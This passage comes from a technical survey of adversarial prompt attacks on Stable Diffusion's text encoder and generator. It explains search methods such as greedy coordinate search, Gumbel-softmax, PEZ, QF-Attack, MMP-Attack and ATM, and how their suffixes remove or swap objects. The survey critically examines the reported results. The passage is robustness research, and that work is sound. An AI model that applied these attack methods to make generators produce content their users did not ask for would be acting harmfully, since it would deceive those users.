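Two details of the algorithms may account for part of that advantage. The paper uses $k$ for both the number of candidates per position and the number of suffix tokens, and reports a value of 5. If that value applies to both, the one-token search can choose from at most 25 replacements, and its 512 copies repeat each one about 20 times. Replacing all five tokens allows 3,125 combinations. The algorithms also accept the best copy in each batch without comparing it with the current prompt, so a step of the one-token search can make the loss worse. Late in the several-token search, about 24% of the copies keep all five tokens, which protects earlier progress. A one-token search with a longer candidate list that kept its best prompt would make a fairer comparison.

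### Learning a distribution over tokens

The Gumbel-softmax method postpones the choice of a token. For each position, the attacker stores one adjustable number $\omega_i$, called a logit, for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, turn the logits into weights:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp\big((\omega_i + n_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\omega_j + n_j)/\tau\big)}, \qquad \tilde{u} = \sum_i p_i u_i$$

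The $n_i$ are fresh random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The encoder receives the weighted average $\tilde{u}$ in place of a token's vector. Every operation is smooth, so the gradient passes through $\tilde{u}$ to the logits, and ordinary gradient descent can adjust them.

The temperature controls how close the average comes to a single token. For three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, and with the random numbers left out, the weights are:

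| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |

At a temperature of 1 the encoder gets a blend of three words, and at 0.1 it gets almost exactly the first word. A blend can have a lower loss than any real prompt. In the toy landscape above, an equal mixture of A and B lies at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and has a loss of −0.14, while the best of the four tokens has a loss of 0.05. An attacker who stopped at this mixture could not type it as a prompt.

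A low temperature removes the blend but weakens the gradient. The derivative of the first weight with respect to its own logit is $p_1(1-p_1)/\tau$, which falls from 0.22 at a temperature of 1 to 0.00045 at 0.1. A common compromise is to start with a high temperature and lower it gradually.

The random numbers keep the search from settling too early. Whatever the temperature, the token with the largest $\omega_i + n_i$ gets the most weight, and in the example the second token does so in 24.5% of draws even though its logit is lower. Du and colleagues use the same randomness after 100 steps of learning, when they draw 100 prompts from the distribution, generate an image from each and keep those that meet their criterion of success. In *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) leave the temperature at 1 throughout and choose the actual words with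 an evolutionary search that samples from the learned distribution.

### Moving free vectors and projecting them

Another approach is to ignore tokens during the search, find the best vectors, and replace each with the nearest token at the end. This usually fails. In the toy landscape, the loss is lowest at $(0, 0.42)$, where it is −0.21. The nearest token is B, whose loss is 0.20, so the attacker gets a poor token and misses D.

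Projecting after every step has the opposite problem. With a step size of 0.1, the first step from A leads to $(0.95, 0.10)$. The nearest token is still A, so the projection returns the search to A every time. Wen and colleagues describe this stagnation in earlier methods, where it makes the step size hard to choose.

Their own method, PEZ, keeps two sets of vectors. The free vectors $P$ can lie anywhere, and $P'$ holds the nearest real tokens. Each step computes the gradient at $P'$ and applies it to $P$:

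$$P' = \text{Proj}(P), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \eta\,\nabla_{P'}\mathcal{L}(P')$$

The encoder only ever receives real tokens, and small steps accumulate in $P$ until they carry it into another token's neighbourhood. Starting from A with $\eta = 0.1$, the toy search runs as follows:

| Step | Free vector | Nearest token | Loss of that token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | A | 0.25 |
| 1 | (0.95, 0.10) | A | 0.25 |
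| 2 | (0.90, 0.20) | A | 0.25 |
| 3 | (0.85, 0.30) | D | 0.05 |
| 4 | (0.80, 0.28) | D | 0.05 |
| 5 | (0.75, 0.26) | D | 0.05 |
| 6 | (0.70, 0.24) | A | 0.25 |

The search finds D on the third step and loses it on the sixth. Williams and colleagues saw the same behaviour with CLIP. The average prompt that PEZ visited was much worse than those of the other searches, but its best prompts matched theirs, so anyone who uses the method has to record the best prompt along the way. In their comparison, PEZ improved more slowly than greedy coordinate search but kept improving for longer, and its prompts led to pictures closer to the originals. It also took much less time, since each step needs only one forward and one backward pass.

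Wen and colleagues designed PEZ to find useful prompts. In one application, they shorten a long prompt by maximising the cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs for the long and short versions. An untargeted encoder-only attack runs the same search but minimises the similarity.

The PEZ experiments also show that it helps to stay with real tokens. In each test, eight tokens were optimised to match a given picture, Stable Diffusion 2 generated new pictures from the result, and a separate CLIP model measured their similarity to the original. On pictures from the LAION collection, PEZ scored 0.697, while free vectors that were not projected onto real tokens scored 0.408. PEZ was also ahead on the other three datasets. The free vectors did badly even though the search and the generator used the same text encoder. One possible reason is that the search fitted only CLIP's summary vector,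 while the generator also uses the encoder's other output vectors.

Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, use the same update for attacks. They first generate a few reference pictures of the target object, then adjust the suffix to bring CLIP's vector for the whole prompt closer to its vectors for those pictures. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses PEZ as a baseline, testing it on image classification with the original optimiser and learning rate.

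### The cost of each gradient

The calculations so far work with any differentiable loss, but the choice of loss determines how much of the model the gradient must pass through. If the loss depends only on the encoder's output, each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through a fairly small network. Shahgir and colleagues ran all their attacks and image generation on one graphics card with 12 GB of memory.

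If the loss depends on the finished image, the gradient with respect to the encoder's output $e(c)$ is a sum over all $T$ denoising steps:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\,e(c)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_0}\left(\prod_{j=1}^{t-1}\frac{\partial z_{j-1}}{\partial z_j}\right)\frac{\partial z_{t-1}}{\partial\,e(c)}$$

The product traces how a change at step $t$ alters every later latent. Computing it requires the network's internal values at each step, and normally all of them have to be kept in memory. Wang and colleagues estimate that 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1 need about 750 GB, or 15 GB per step if it divides evenly. In *You Only Look One Step*, Dou, Li and colleagues (2025) add that such long products can shrink towards zero or grow out of control, which makes the gradient hard to use even with enough memory.

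Gradient checkpointing saves memory but takes more time. The computer stores only the latent from each step and discards the network's internal values. When the backward calculation reaches a step, it runs that step again to recover them. Fifty latents for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels take up about 3 MB, so the memory needed stays close to that of a single step. Each step needs one extra forward pass, which adds a third to the total time if a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes.

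Shortcuts save time as well by giving up an exact gradient. Wang and colleagues run the sampler without recording anything until step $t$, record the next $K$ steps, and then skip the rest by estimating the clean latent directly:

$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_{t-K} - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_{t-K}}\;\hat{\epsilon}_\theta(z_{t-K})}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_{t-K}}}$$

Here $\bar{\alpha}_{t-K}$ is the share of the signal's variance that remains at that noise level. Backpropagation then runs through only $K$ steps, however many the sampler takes in total. The gradient leaves out the prompt's influence on the other steps, so the choice of $t$ matters. According to earlier work that Williams and colleagues discuss, a prompt strongly influences the image during only a narrow range of steps.

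Dou and colleagues derive a similar shortcut from parallel sampling. Each latent equals the starting noise plus the sum of all the updates up to that point, so the final latent depends directly on every step. An exact gradient would require inverting a large matrix that describes how the steps affect each other. They replace this inverse with the identity matrix, which ignores the steps' effects on each other, and backpropagate through only one step. This took about 90% less computation than the full gradient, with equal or better results in tasks such as imitating a style. The method could in principle also adjust prompt vectors, but the main tasks adjust the starting noise or the model's weights.

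Even a free gradient would not make every search affordable on the generator, because the exact checks have a cost of their own:

| Search | Gradients | Further runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy coordinate search on the encoder, as in Shahgir and colleagues | 100 | 51,200 encoder runs |
| PEZ on the encoder, as in Wen and colleagues | 3,000 | None |
| Gumbel-softmax on the generator, as in Du and colleagues | 100 | 100 images after the search |
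| Greedy coordinate search moved to the generator, with the same settings | 100 | 51,200 images |

At two seconds per image, the last search would take 28 hours for one prompt, so greedy searches mostly use only the encoder. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, Zhuang and colleagues chose text similarity because of the computation an image loss requires.

However, the loss that takes less compute may lead to the wrong prompt. In the prompt recovery experiments, the gradient searches beat an ordinary captioning model, BLIP-2, on CLIP similarity, the quantity they were optimising. But BLIP-2's captions produced pictures closer to the originals than most of the searches did. Wen and colleagues likewise found that prompts longer than about 16 tokens continued to lower the loss without improving the generated pictures. An attack that lowers text similarity can fail in the same way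 if it shifts the encoder's output a lot but changes the image little.

### Keeping the changed prompt close to the clean one

Without constraints, a search often adds words that name the desired change. For example, the easiest way to get a car into a picture is to append the word "car", but that is an ordinary request, not an attack. Researchers limit this with fixed rules about which tokens the search may use and with penalties in the loss.

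A mask fixes selected positions. Du and colleagues set a number $M_k$ to 0 where the prompt names the desired object and to 1 elsewhere, then compute

$$c'_k \leftarrow (1 - M_k)\,c_k + M_k\,c'_k$$

so that the noun always returns to its original value. Zhang, Wang and Liu likewise keep the nouns when they substitute words. A mask guarantees that a word stays in the prompt, but its meaning can still shift with its neighbours. If "man" is fixed and "young" is not, the search can ask for "a missing man".

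For attacks that should change a picture's style and leave its subject alone, Zhang, Wang and Liu apply a different kind of mask to the encoder's output. They take a prompt about a dalmatian, replace the dog with other subjects such as a ladybird, and look for numbers in the output vector that are higher for the dalmatian in most of the comparisons. A penalty on changes to those numbers,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\big\|m\odot(f_c - f_{c'})\big\|^2$$

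then discourages the search from losing the dog. Here $f_c$ and $f_{c'}$ are the output vectors for the clean and the changed prompt, $d$ is their length, and $m$ is 1 for the selected numbers and 0 for the others.

An attacker can easily forbid certain tokens in any of these searches. Shahgir and colleagues set the gradient entry of each forbidden token to infinity before they draw up the shortlist, which gives it the worst possible estimate. In a projection method, the attacker removes the forbidden tokens from the table before looking up the nearest remaining token. Zhang, Wang and Liu remove all non-English tokens, along with those that make up words close in meaning to the target. Banning only the target word achieves little. When Shahgir and colleagues tried to turn a backpack into a castle and banned "castle", the search used "palace" and "chateau", or assembled the word from fragments,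 and was as effective as before.

Fluency penalties discourage strings of unrelated words. A language model predicts the next token, and the loss rises when the attack chooses tokens that the model considers unlikely. Wen and colleagues combine the two aims as

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}}$$

with $\lambda = 0.003$ in their main tests on language models. In a greedy search, the penalty can enter the shortlist instead. AutoDAN, another method from language-model research, adds one token at a time and ranks the candidates by the gradient estimate plus the logarithm of the token's probability. CLIP doesn't predict words, so Williams and colleagues borrowed the probabilities from GPT-2, an older language model, through an approximate mapping between the two models' token vectors. Of the gradient searches they tried, only this one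 produced readable prompts.

A large enough gain on the attack can outweigh a penalty, but not a mask or a ban. Du and colleagues use a fluency penalty and one based on BERTScore, which matches each token of the clean prompt with the most similar token of the changed one. On long prompts, removing both penalties raised the success rate from 81.2% to 91.3% but lowered the text similarity from 0.84 to 0.37. The fluency penalty preserved more of the similarity, keeping it at 0.79 on its own, compared with 0.51 for the BERTScore penalty alone.

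The strictest approach allows only replacements that should preserve the meaning. Wang and colleagues use only synonyms, taken from a dictionary or from ChatGPT. Ebrahimi and colleagues, in their attacks on a classifier of film reviews, required the old and new words to have the same part of speech and a cosine similarity above 0.8, and they did not replace function words. Only 41 attacks with one or two changes met these conditions, equal to about 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. One of these still replaced "exudes" with "infuses", which is not a synonym.

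## Experiments on the text encoder alone

Five studies from 2023 and 2024 tested encoder-only attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, generating pictures only after the search had ended. All three versions have a CLIP text encoder, so these early results may not hold for newer generators that use a different encoder, such as T5, or combine several.

### Removing content with five characters

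Zhuang and colleagues called their method QF-Attack, for query-free attack. They asked ChatGPT for 20 simple scenes, added five characters to each prompt and generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They chose the characters with three searches that minimised the text similarity. The gradient search took 100 steps. The genetic search randomly altered a population of 20 candidates over 50 generations and ranked them by text similarity. The greedy search picked the characters that lowered the similarity most. As a control, Zhuang and colleagues added random characters.

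The table gives average CLIP scores. For the untargeted attack, the score compares the image with the clean prompt. For the targeted attack, it compares the image with the name of the object the attack is meant to remove. In both columns, a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Five characters chosen by | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the prompt | 0.277 | 0.229 |
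| Chance | 0.271 | 0.223 |
| Greedy search | 0.255 | 0.204 |
| Gradient search | 0.226 | 0.189 |
| Genetic search | 0.203 | 0.186 |

Random characters barely lowered the score, so Stable Diffusion is robust to most short nonsense strings, and an attacker has to search for the harmful ones.

The genetic search did better than the gradient method in the untargeted attack, perhaps because it scored about 1,000 candidates while the gradient method took 100 steps. Zhuang and colleagues do not report the text similarities that each search reached, so the genetic search may have found prompts with a lower similarity, or prompts with the same similarity that happened to do more damage to the pictures. In the targeted attack, the two searches differ by only 0.003, with standard deviations of about 0.04.

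To remove the young man and keep the snake, the search has to know which numbers in the encoder's output relate to the man. Zhuang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for ten sentences that end in "and a young man", on subjects such as a bird in the sky, and made a copy of each sentence without that phrase. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the encoder's outputs for sentence $i$ and its shortened copy. The mask $I$ selects the $j$-th number if

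$$\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{sign}(d_{i,j})\Big| > \varepsilon n$$

with $n = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.9$. Zhuang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote, but a sum of ten signs can exceed 9 only if all ten agree. If the signs were random, one number in 512 would pass. The attack then minimises the cosine similarity over the selected numbers alone:

$$\min_{c'}\ \cos\big(e(c)\odot I,\ e(c')\odot I\big)$$

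Zhang, Wang and Liu select numbers in nearly the same way for their attacks on style, but they protect the selected numbers from change.

Some of the numbers the mask selects could reflect the sentence's length or structure rather than the man, because each shortened copy drops "and a" along with "young man" and so ends four words earlier. Replacing "young man" with another noun phrase of the same length would have avoided this problem.

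The targeted scores measure only whether the unwanted object disappears. Zhuang and colleagues show examples in which the rest of the picture survives, such as an apple that remains after its plate disappears, but do not report how often this happens. Zhang, Wang and Liu measured this for attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.1 that used five suffix tokens and were meant to change a picture's style but keep its subject. They count an attack as successful if at least one of ten images has the new style.

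| Prompt | Attacks that produced the new style | Images that kept the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17.5% | 93.2% |
| Attack that protects the subject | 28.3% | 87.8% |
| Attack without this protection | 66.5% | 71.4% |

Most of the unprotected attack's advantage thus disappeared when the search had to preserve the subject. Success rates for removal or restyling mean little without a measure of what the attack preserved.

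When Zhuang and colleagues attacked the prompt "A black bicycle against a brick wall" with a string that began with a capital E, some of the pictures resembled the robot from the film *WALL-E*. To test whether "wall" and "E" had simply combined into the film's title, they tried three plainer additions, with ten images each from the same seeds. The CLIP score was 0.293 for the clean prompt, 0.297 with "E", 0.291 with "WALLE" and 0.285 with "-E", but 0.217 with the original string. Only a few of the "-E" pictures showed a robot. The accidental pun is therefore not enough to explain the attack on this prompt, and the other characters in the string must matter too, though the test does not show what they contribute.

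### Replacing one object with another

Replacing an object in a generated picture is harder than removing it, because the picture must lack the original object and also contain a specific new one. *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents MMP-Attack, which was developed to replace objects.

They first compared CLIP's text and image vectors. They filled 100 sentence templates with each of "cat", "dog", "bird" and "person", then computed a text vector for each of the 400 prompts and an image vector for a picture that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from it. The image vectors formed a separate cluster for each subject, but the text vectors of prompts from the same template lay close together whatever their subject. A search that relies on text vectors could therefore match the form of a sentence instead of the object it names.

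MMP-Attack uses both kinds of vector as targets:

$$\max_{c'}\ \cos\big(v(c'),\,v_{\text{image}}\big) + \lambda\cos\big(v(c'),\,v_{\text{text}}\big)$$

Here $v(c')$ is CLIP's summary vector for the prompt with its suffix, $v_{\text{image}}$ comes from one reference picture of the new object, and $v_{\text{text}}$ comes from the phrase "a photo of" followed by the object's name. Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1. Their search follows the same principle as PEZ, takes 10,000 steps and keeps the best suffix it finds. The suffix consists of four whole English words, and the search may not use the target word or the 20 tokens closest to it.

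The formula has no term for the original object, so if the car disappears when the attack adds a bird, that is a side effect of moving the summary vector towards birds.

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues used five categories (car, dog, person, bird and knife), which give 20 combinations of an original and a new object. They searched for one suffix per combination, generated 100 images with each suffix, and then ran an object detector on each image.

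| Attack | Original absent, version 1.4 | New object present, version 1.4 | Both, version 1.4 | Both, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Four random tokens | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Genetic search, text target | 19.7% | 27.4% | 14.2% | 5.5% |
| Greedy coordinate search, text target | 49.9% | 51.0% | 43.2% | 29.9% |
| MMP-Attack | 92.0% | 87.2% | 81.8% | 86.4% |

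The genetic search is adapted from QF-Attack, with 32 characters and 10,000 encoder runs. It performed clearly worse than a gradient-guided search with the same target, whereas the genetic search did better in the experiments by Zhuang and colleagues. The two comparisons differ in task, budgets and whether the searches choose characters or tokens, so neither shows which method is better in general.

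MMP-Attack differs from the other attacks in both its target and its search method, so the table alone cannot show how much each contributes. Yang and colleagues therefore varied $\lambda$, the weight on the text target. With $\lambda = 0$, the search uses only the reference picture as its target. Success rose somewhat as $\lambda$ increased to 0.1 and fell rapidly beyond that, so the picture accounts for most of the success, and too much weight on the text reduces it. One possible reason is that the clean prompts already have the form "a photo of car". Yang and colleagues' own observation implies that the text vector for "a photo of bird" should lie close to that of such a prompt, so moving toward the text target would change the prompt's vector very little.

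Searches that began with the permitted token closest to the new object's name reached 81.8%, compared with 74.4% for searches that began with random tokens.

Each figure is based on 2,000 images, but these come from only 20 suffixes, and each clean prompt names one common object with no setting. A success rate of 81.8% on such prompts is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a prompt that describes a whole scene.

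The experiment helps to interpret the scores from QF-Attack. Without an attack, the average CLIP score between a picture and the name of an object that should not be in it was 0.200 on version 1.4. After MMP-Attack, which usually put the object there, it was 0.265. The 0.203 from Zhuang and colleagues' genetic search is close to the score of an unrelated picture, though this comparison is rough because they scored their pictures against longer descriptions.

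Some suffixes contain an obvious hint, such as "buick" when the new object is a car. Others work only with all of their words. The search found "rwby migration reed mone" for turning a car into a bird. Stable Diffusion still drew cars with any one of these words alone, but drew birds with all four. Yang and colleagues call the four words unrelated to birds, although "migration" and "reed" have a fairly clear connection.

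They also tested each suffix on the three categories not used in its search. Success rates ranged from 34.0% to 99.0% and averaged 68.5% over the 20 suffixes. A suffix that turns cars into birds will thus often turn dogs and knives into birds too, so it does not depend on a particular weakness of the word "car".

### Which replacements succeed

Shahgir and colleagues asked why some replacements are so much harder than others. Their search maximises

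$$S(c') = w_t\cos\big(H(c_t),H(c')\big) - w_s\cos\big(H(c),H(c')\big)$$

where $c_t$ is a target prompt that differs from the clean prompt $c$ in one noun. $H$ joins the encoder's vectors at all 77 positions into one long vector, unlike the single summary vector in MMP-Attack. Both weights are 1 in the main experiments.

The experiment used 100 handwritten pairs of clean and target prompts, with ten attacks per pair on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Each attack used five suffix tokens and produced five images, and a vision-language model judged which prompt each image matched. An attack succeeded if at least three of the five images matched the target prompt and not the clean one. If one prompt described a cabin and the other a backpack, for example, an image showing both counted as a failure.

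The search that changes many tokens per step succeeded in 26.4% of attacks, and the search that changes one token per step succeeded in 24.4%, a difference of 20 attacks out of 1,000. If the attacks were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 percentage points, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either search.

The differences between pairs were far larger. All ten attacks that tried to turn a swan on a lake into a horse failed, while attacks in the opposite direction had a success rate of 0.9. For a man and a woman reading in a library, the rates were 0.7 from man to woman and 0.5 from woman to man. Attacks between a dragon and a knight beside a treasure chest failed in both directions.

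Shahgir and colleagues first suspected that natural scenes, such as a swan on a lake rather than a horse on a lake, make easier targets. They measured naturalness by perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns a sentence high probability, and compared the perplexities of the target and clean prompts. The difference in perplexity had almost no correlation with attack success (0.05).

Two other measurements did better. The base success rate is the share of images that show the target when Stable Diffusion receives the plain target prompt, estimated from 64 images. An attacker can hardly expect a suffix to produce something that the model often fails to draw on request. The baseline distance difference needs only the text encoder. It uses a baseline prompt $b$, in which a padding token takes the place of the noun, as in "a ___ swimming in a lake":

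$$\Delta_2 = \cos\big(H(c_t),H(b)\big) - \cos\big(H(c),H(b)\big)$$

The pictures that Stable Diffusion makes from $b$ show what it draws by default when the prompt names no subject.

For 50 pairs of scenes, each attacked in both directions, the average success rates were:

| Base success rate of the target | $\Delta_2$ below 0 | $\Delta_2$ of 0 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 0.60 (27 cases) | 0.172 (31 cases) |
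| Below 0.9 | 0.174 (23 cases) | 0.047 (19 cases) |

Each measurement adds information to the other. In every row, success is about 3.5 times as high when $\Delta_2$ is negative, and in every column it is about 3.5 times as high when the base success rate is at least 0.9. Taken separately, the two are almost equally useful. Average success is 0.37 instead of 0.12 when the base success rate is high, and 0.40 instead of 0.12 when $\Delta_2$ is negative.

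Shahgir and colleagues describe $\Delta_2$ as a difference in distance but compute it with cosine similarity, which falls as distance grows, so the meaning of its sign is unclear. If it were a difference in distance, a negative value would mean that the target prompt lies closer to the baseline than the clean prompt does, which would fit the idea that a suffix can easily push the model back to its default. The formula implies the opposite, that a negative value should mean the target lies farther away. The table supports using $\Delta_2$ as a predictor, but it can't support an explanation until someone settles the sign. The four groups are also small, and Shahgir and colleagues did not test the predictor on another generator.

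The number of suffix tokens also limits success. For some pairs, such as a red panda and a car in a forest, Shahgir and colleagues could cut the suffix to two tokens, but they needed all five to turn a guitar in a music shop into a piano. Zhang, Wang and Liu measured the effect across 100 prompts and ten target objects on the same version of Stable Diffusion. At least one of ten images showed the target in 4.8% of cases with one token, 24.4% with three and 35.1% with five.

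The kind of token also matters. When Shahgir and colleagues restricted the suffix to five ASCII tokens, the kind of string that QF-Attack adds, it could remove the young man from the picture with the snake but could not move a bee from a flower to a leaf. They suspect that such characters disturb the encoder's output without adding information about a new object. This fits Yang and colleagues' experiment, in which replacement was harder.

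### Words other than nouns

All the replacements so far swap one noun for another. Shahariar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Parts of Speech*, extended the test to proper nouns, adjectives, verbs, numerals and adverbs. For each of the six word classes, counting nouns, they took 20 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and made five target prompts per caption by changing one word, which gave 600 pairs. Software proposed the new words, and an annotator replaced 97 of them because the resulting prompt was not meaningful or would be hard to show in a picture.

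Shahariar and colleagues ran Shahgir and colleagues' many-token search on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ten suffix tokens. The unrestricted version of the search could put the target word itself into the suffix, while the restricted version banned the word and its fragments.

| Word class | Success, unrestricted | Success, restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Proper noun | 0.40 | 0.31 |
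| Adjective | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Verb | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Numeral | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Adverb | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The figure for nouns looks much better than the 26.4% of Shahgir and colleagues, but Shahariar and colleagues ran five attacks per pair and counted the pair as a success if any of them worked. A rate of 0.65 by this rule is compatible with anything from 13% to 65% of individual attacks succeeding. The studies of replacement all define success differently:

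| Study | Suffix | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 4 tokens | One image that contains the new object and not the original |
| Zhang, Wang and Liu | 5 tokens | At least one of ten images that shows the target |
| Shahgir and colleagues | 5 tokens | At least three of five images that match only the target prompt |
| Shahariar and colleagues | 10 tokens | At least four of seven images that pass a CLIP threshold, in at least one of five attacks |

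Comparisons between word classes within the study are safer, because the same rule applies to every class. *RT2I-Bench*, a later benchmark, similarly uses one framework to compare the effectiveness, transferability and stealthiness of attacks.

Even when the search could put the target noun directly into the suffix, all five attacks failed for 35 of the 100 noun pairs. Shahgir and colleagues failed every time they tried to turn a red car blue, but Shahariar and colleagues report several successful colour changes, such as turning a white swan black. The longer suffix and extra attempts may explain the difference. Some of the successes were partial, and attempts to turn a purple grape green often produced a mixture of the two colours.

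Shahariar and colleagues offer two explanations for the order of the word classes, one of which is this kind of fusion. A picture can contain a car and a motorcycle, or a swan that is partly black and partly white, but it can't show a person who is both standing and lying down. If a suffix usually adds content without fully removing the original, the easiest changes should be those where the original and the added content can appear together. The examples fit this idea, though Shahariar and colleagues did not count how often fusion occurs in each class.

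The other explanation involves critical tokens, whose removal makes an attack fail. For every successful suffix, Shahariar and colleagues replaced each possible combination of tokens with the end marker, generated one image per combination and asked a vision-language model whether the image still matched the target. Unrestricted suffixes averaged 7.8 critical tokens out of ten for nouns, 7.9 for adjectives, 8.2 for verbs and 9.0 for adverbs. The researchers conclude that some word classes resist attacks because the search has to find more tokens that work together.

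The data only weakly support this conclusion. Nouns and adjectives have nearly the same number of critical tokens, yet the attack succeeded more than twice as often for nouns. The average for adverbs comes from only three suffixes. The definition is also a problem, because Shahariar and colleagues define the critical tokens as the smallest set whose removal breaks the attack. If an attack fails only after losing eight or nine tokens, its suffix is highly redundant, which is the opposite of depending on every word. However, their follow-up test is evidence against such redundancy. When they removed various combinations of the critical tokens, the average success rate fell to 0.195 for nouns and 0.078 for adverbs.

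Zhang, Wang and Liu kept the nouns in a prompt and compared attacks that replaced different classes of the other words. Replacing only prepositions gave a success rate of 7.3%, adjectives and adverbs 8.3%, and verbs 14.7%. Replacing all of these at once gave 44.8%, more than adding five tokens at the end. The researchers suggest that verbs may carry more of a scene's meaning, but a prompt may also have more verb tokens than prepositions, which would give the search more tokens to change.

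Like Yang and colleagues, Shahariar and colleagues found that a suffix made for one prompt can work on others. One suffix that turned an aeroplane into a motorcycle did the same to a car and a bird. Another turned purple, green and yellow cups blue. They give examples but no success rates. They also ran a test that helps to explain why suffixes can be reused. They passed the clean prompt and the suffix through the encoder separately, joined the two sets of vectors and gave the result to the generator. For every successful attack they tried, the picture still matched the target.

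### Encoder, generator or training data

In the test with separately encoded parts, the suffix could not distort the encoding of the prompt, because the encoder never processed the two together. The generator received one set of vectors that describes a white swan and another that, by itself, leads to a black one, and it produced a black swan. For replacements, the failure therefore looks more like a conflict between two descriptions than a distorted encoding of one. This differs from the premise of QF-Attack, which is that the text encoder is fragile and a few characters can distort its encoding of the prompt.

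That account is incomplete, because an ordinary conflict does not have the same effect. Yang and colleagues note that appending the name of the new object to the prompt does not work. The search must find a suffix that both adds a new request and outweighs the original one. Successful suffixes might do this by drawing cross-attention weight away from the rest of the prompt, since the total weight is fixed, but none of the five studies measured this. Short strings of punctuation that only remove an object may work differently. Shahariar and colleagues added 5, 20 and 50 non-alphabetic characters to a prompt about a purple cup, and the cup stayed purple.

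Zhang, Wang and Liu come closest to separating the encoder's effect from the generator's. They used CLIP to classify the text of the changed prompts. Over suffixes of one to five tokens, an average of 21.8% of all attacks succeeded, compared with 66.9% of those whose prompts CLIP assigned to the target category. The position of the summary vector is thus a strong predictor of success. Still, for about a third of the prompts assigned to the target category, none of the ten images showed the target. The cause of these failures must lie outside the summary vector, either in the encoder's vectors at other positions or in the generator.

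They also looked at the first attention map, which records how the parts of the unfinished image respond to the prompt at the start of denoising. In 83.6% of the successful attacks with one suffix token, they could already recognise the target's outline in this map. This places the decision very early in the process. However, they inspected only successful attacks, so the same outlines may also appear in attacks that fail later.

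The generator's limits explain part of the pattern across word classes. Shahariar and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion often draws the wrong number of animals when a clean prompt asks for one to ten. A suffix can't reliably change three birds into five if the model can't draw five birds when asked. In the human ratings, most pictures from attacks on numerals matched neither the original number nor the new one. Adverbs raise a similar problem, since a bench "beautifully" shaded by a tree looks much like one that is "partly" shaded. The encoder's vectors for such prompts also lie close together. Shahariar and colleagues argue that this gives the search too little distance to work with, but it could equally mean that the two prompts ask for almost the same picture.

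The low success rates for numerals and adverbs are therefore poor evidence of robustness. Shahgir and colleagues' base success rate would have been the right control. Shahariar and colleagues could have generated images from all 600 plain target prompts, then compared word classes using only the targets that the model can draw. Among such targets in Shahgir and colleagues' table, the encoder measurement still separates successes from failures, with rates of 0.60 and 0.172, so a generator's inability to draw the target does not fully explain why attacks fail, at least for nouns.

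The usual explanation for the asymmetry between swans and horses is bias in the training data, since a model trained on many images of swans on lakes should readily default to them. Shahgir and colleagues' padding test shows that such defaults exist. A failed perplexity test is only weak evidence against this explanation, because the perplexities came from a language model trained on general text rather than image captions. But the defaults could come from CLIP's training data, the image generator's training data, or the way either network learned. We cannot tell which from their experiments, because every attack used the same generator and encoder. Counting how often swans and horses appear on lakes in the two sets of training captions would test the explanation directly, but none of the five studies did this.

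## Experiments on the whole generator

An encoder-only search passes over any change that barely moves the text vectors. If the denoising network turns two nearly identical sets of vectors into different pictures, the search will miss that failure. A loss computed on the finished image can find it, because the gradient then has an additional factor:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial c'} = \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial e}\cdot\frac{\partial e}{\partial c'}$$

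The middle factor measures how strongly the picture responds to each number in the encoder's output. Text similarity omits this factor, so changing numbers that the generator hardly uses can lower the similarity as much as changing numbers that determine whether a man appears.

Besides the computation it takes, the image loss requires software to judge every picture during the search, and those judgments can be wrong. It is also unclear from a bad picture whether the failure arose in the encoder or the generator, because the gradient runs through both. To locate a fault in denoising, researchers have to hold the text vectors fixed or switch them partway through generation.

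### ATM: from a classifier back to the words

Du and colleagues call their method ATM, for Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models, and ran it on Stable Diffusion. For each clean prompt, the search goes as follows:

1. Draw a changed prompt from a Gumbel-softmax distribution over tokens. The distribution can replace words or add new ones.
2. Apply a mask that restores the noun naming the requested object.
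3. Generate an image from the changed prompt.
4. Let a CLIP classifier score the image against all 1,000 ImageNet classes.
5. Compute the loss, send the gradient back to the distribution and adjust it.

After 100 rounds, ATM tests 100 prompts from the learned distribution and keeps those that produce an image CLIP misclassifies. ATM therefore generates about 200 images per clean prompt, or about 200,000 for a full run over 1,000 classes.

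The part of the loss that drives the attack is a margin loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max\Big(0,\; h_y(x) - \max_{i\neq y} h_i(x) + \kappa\Big)$$
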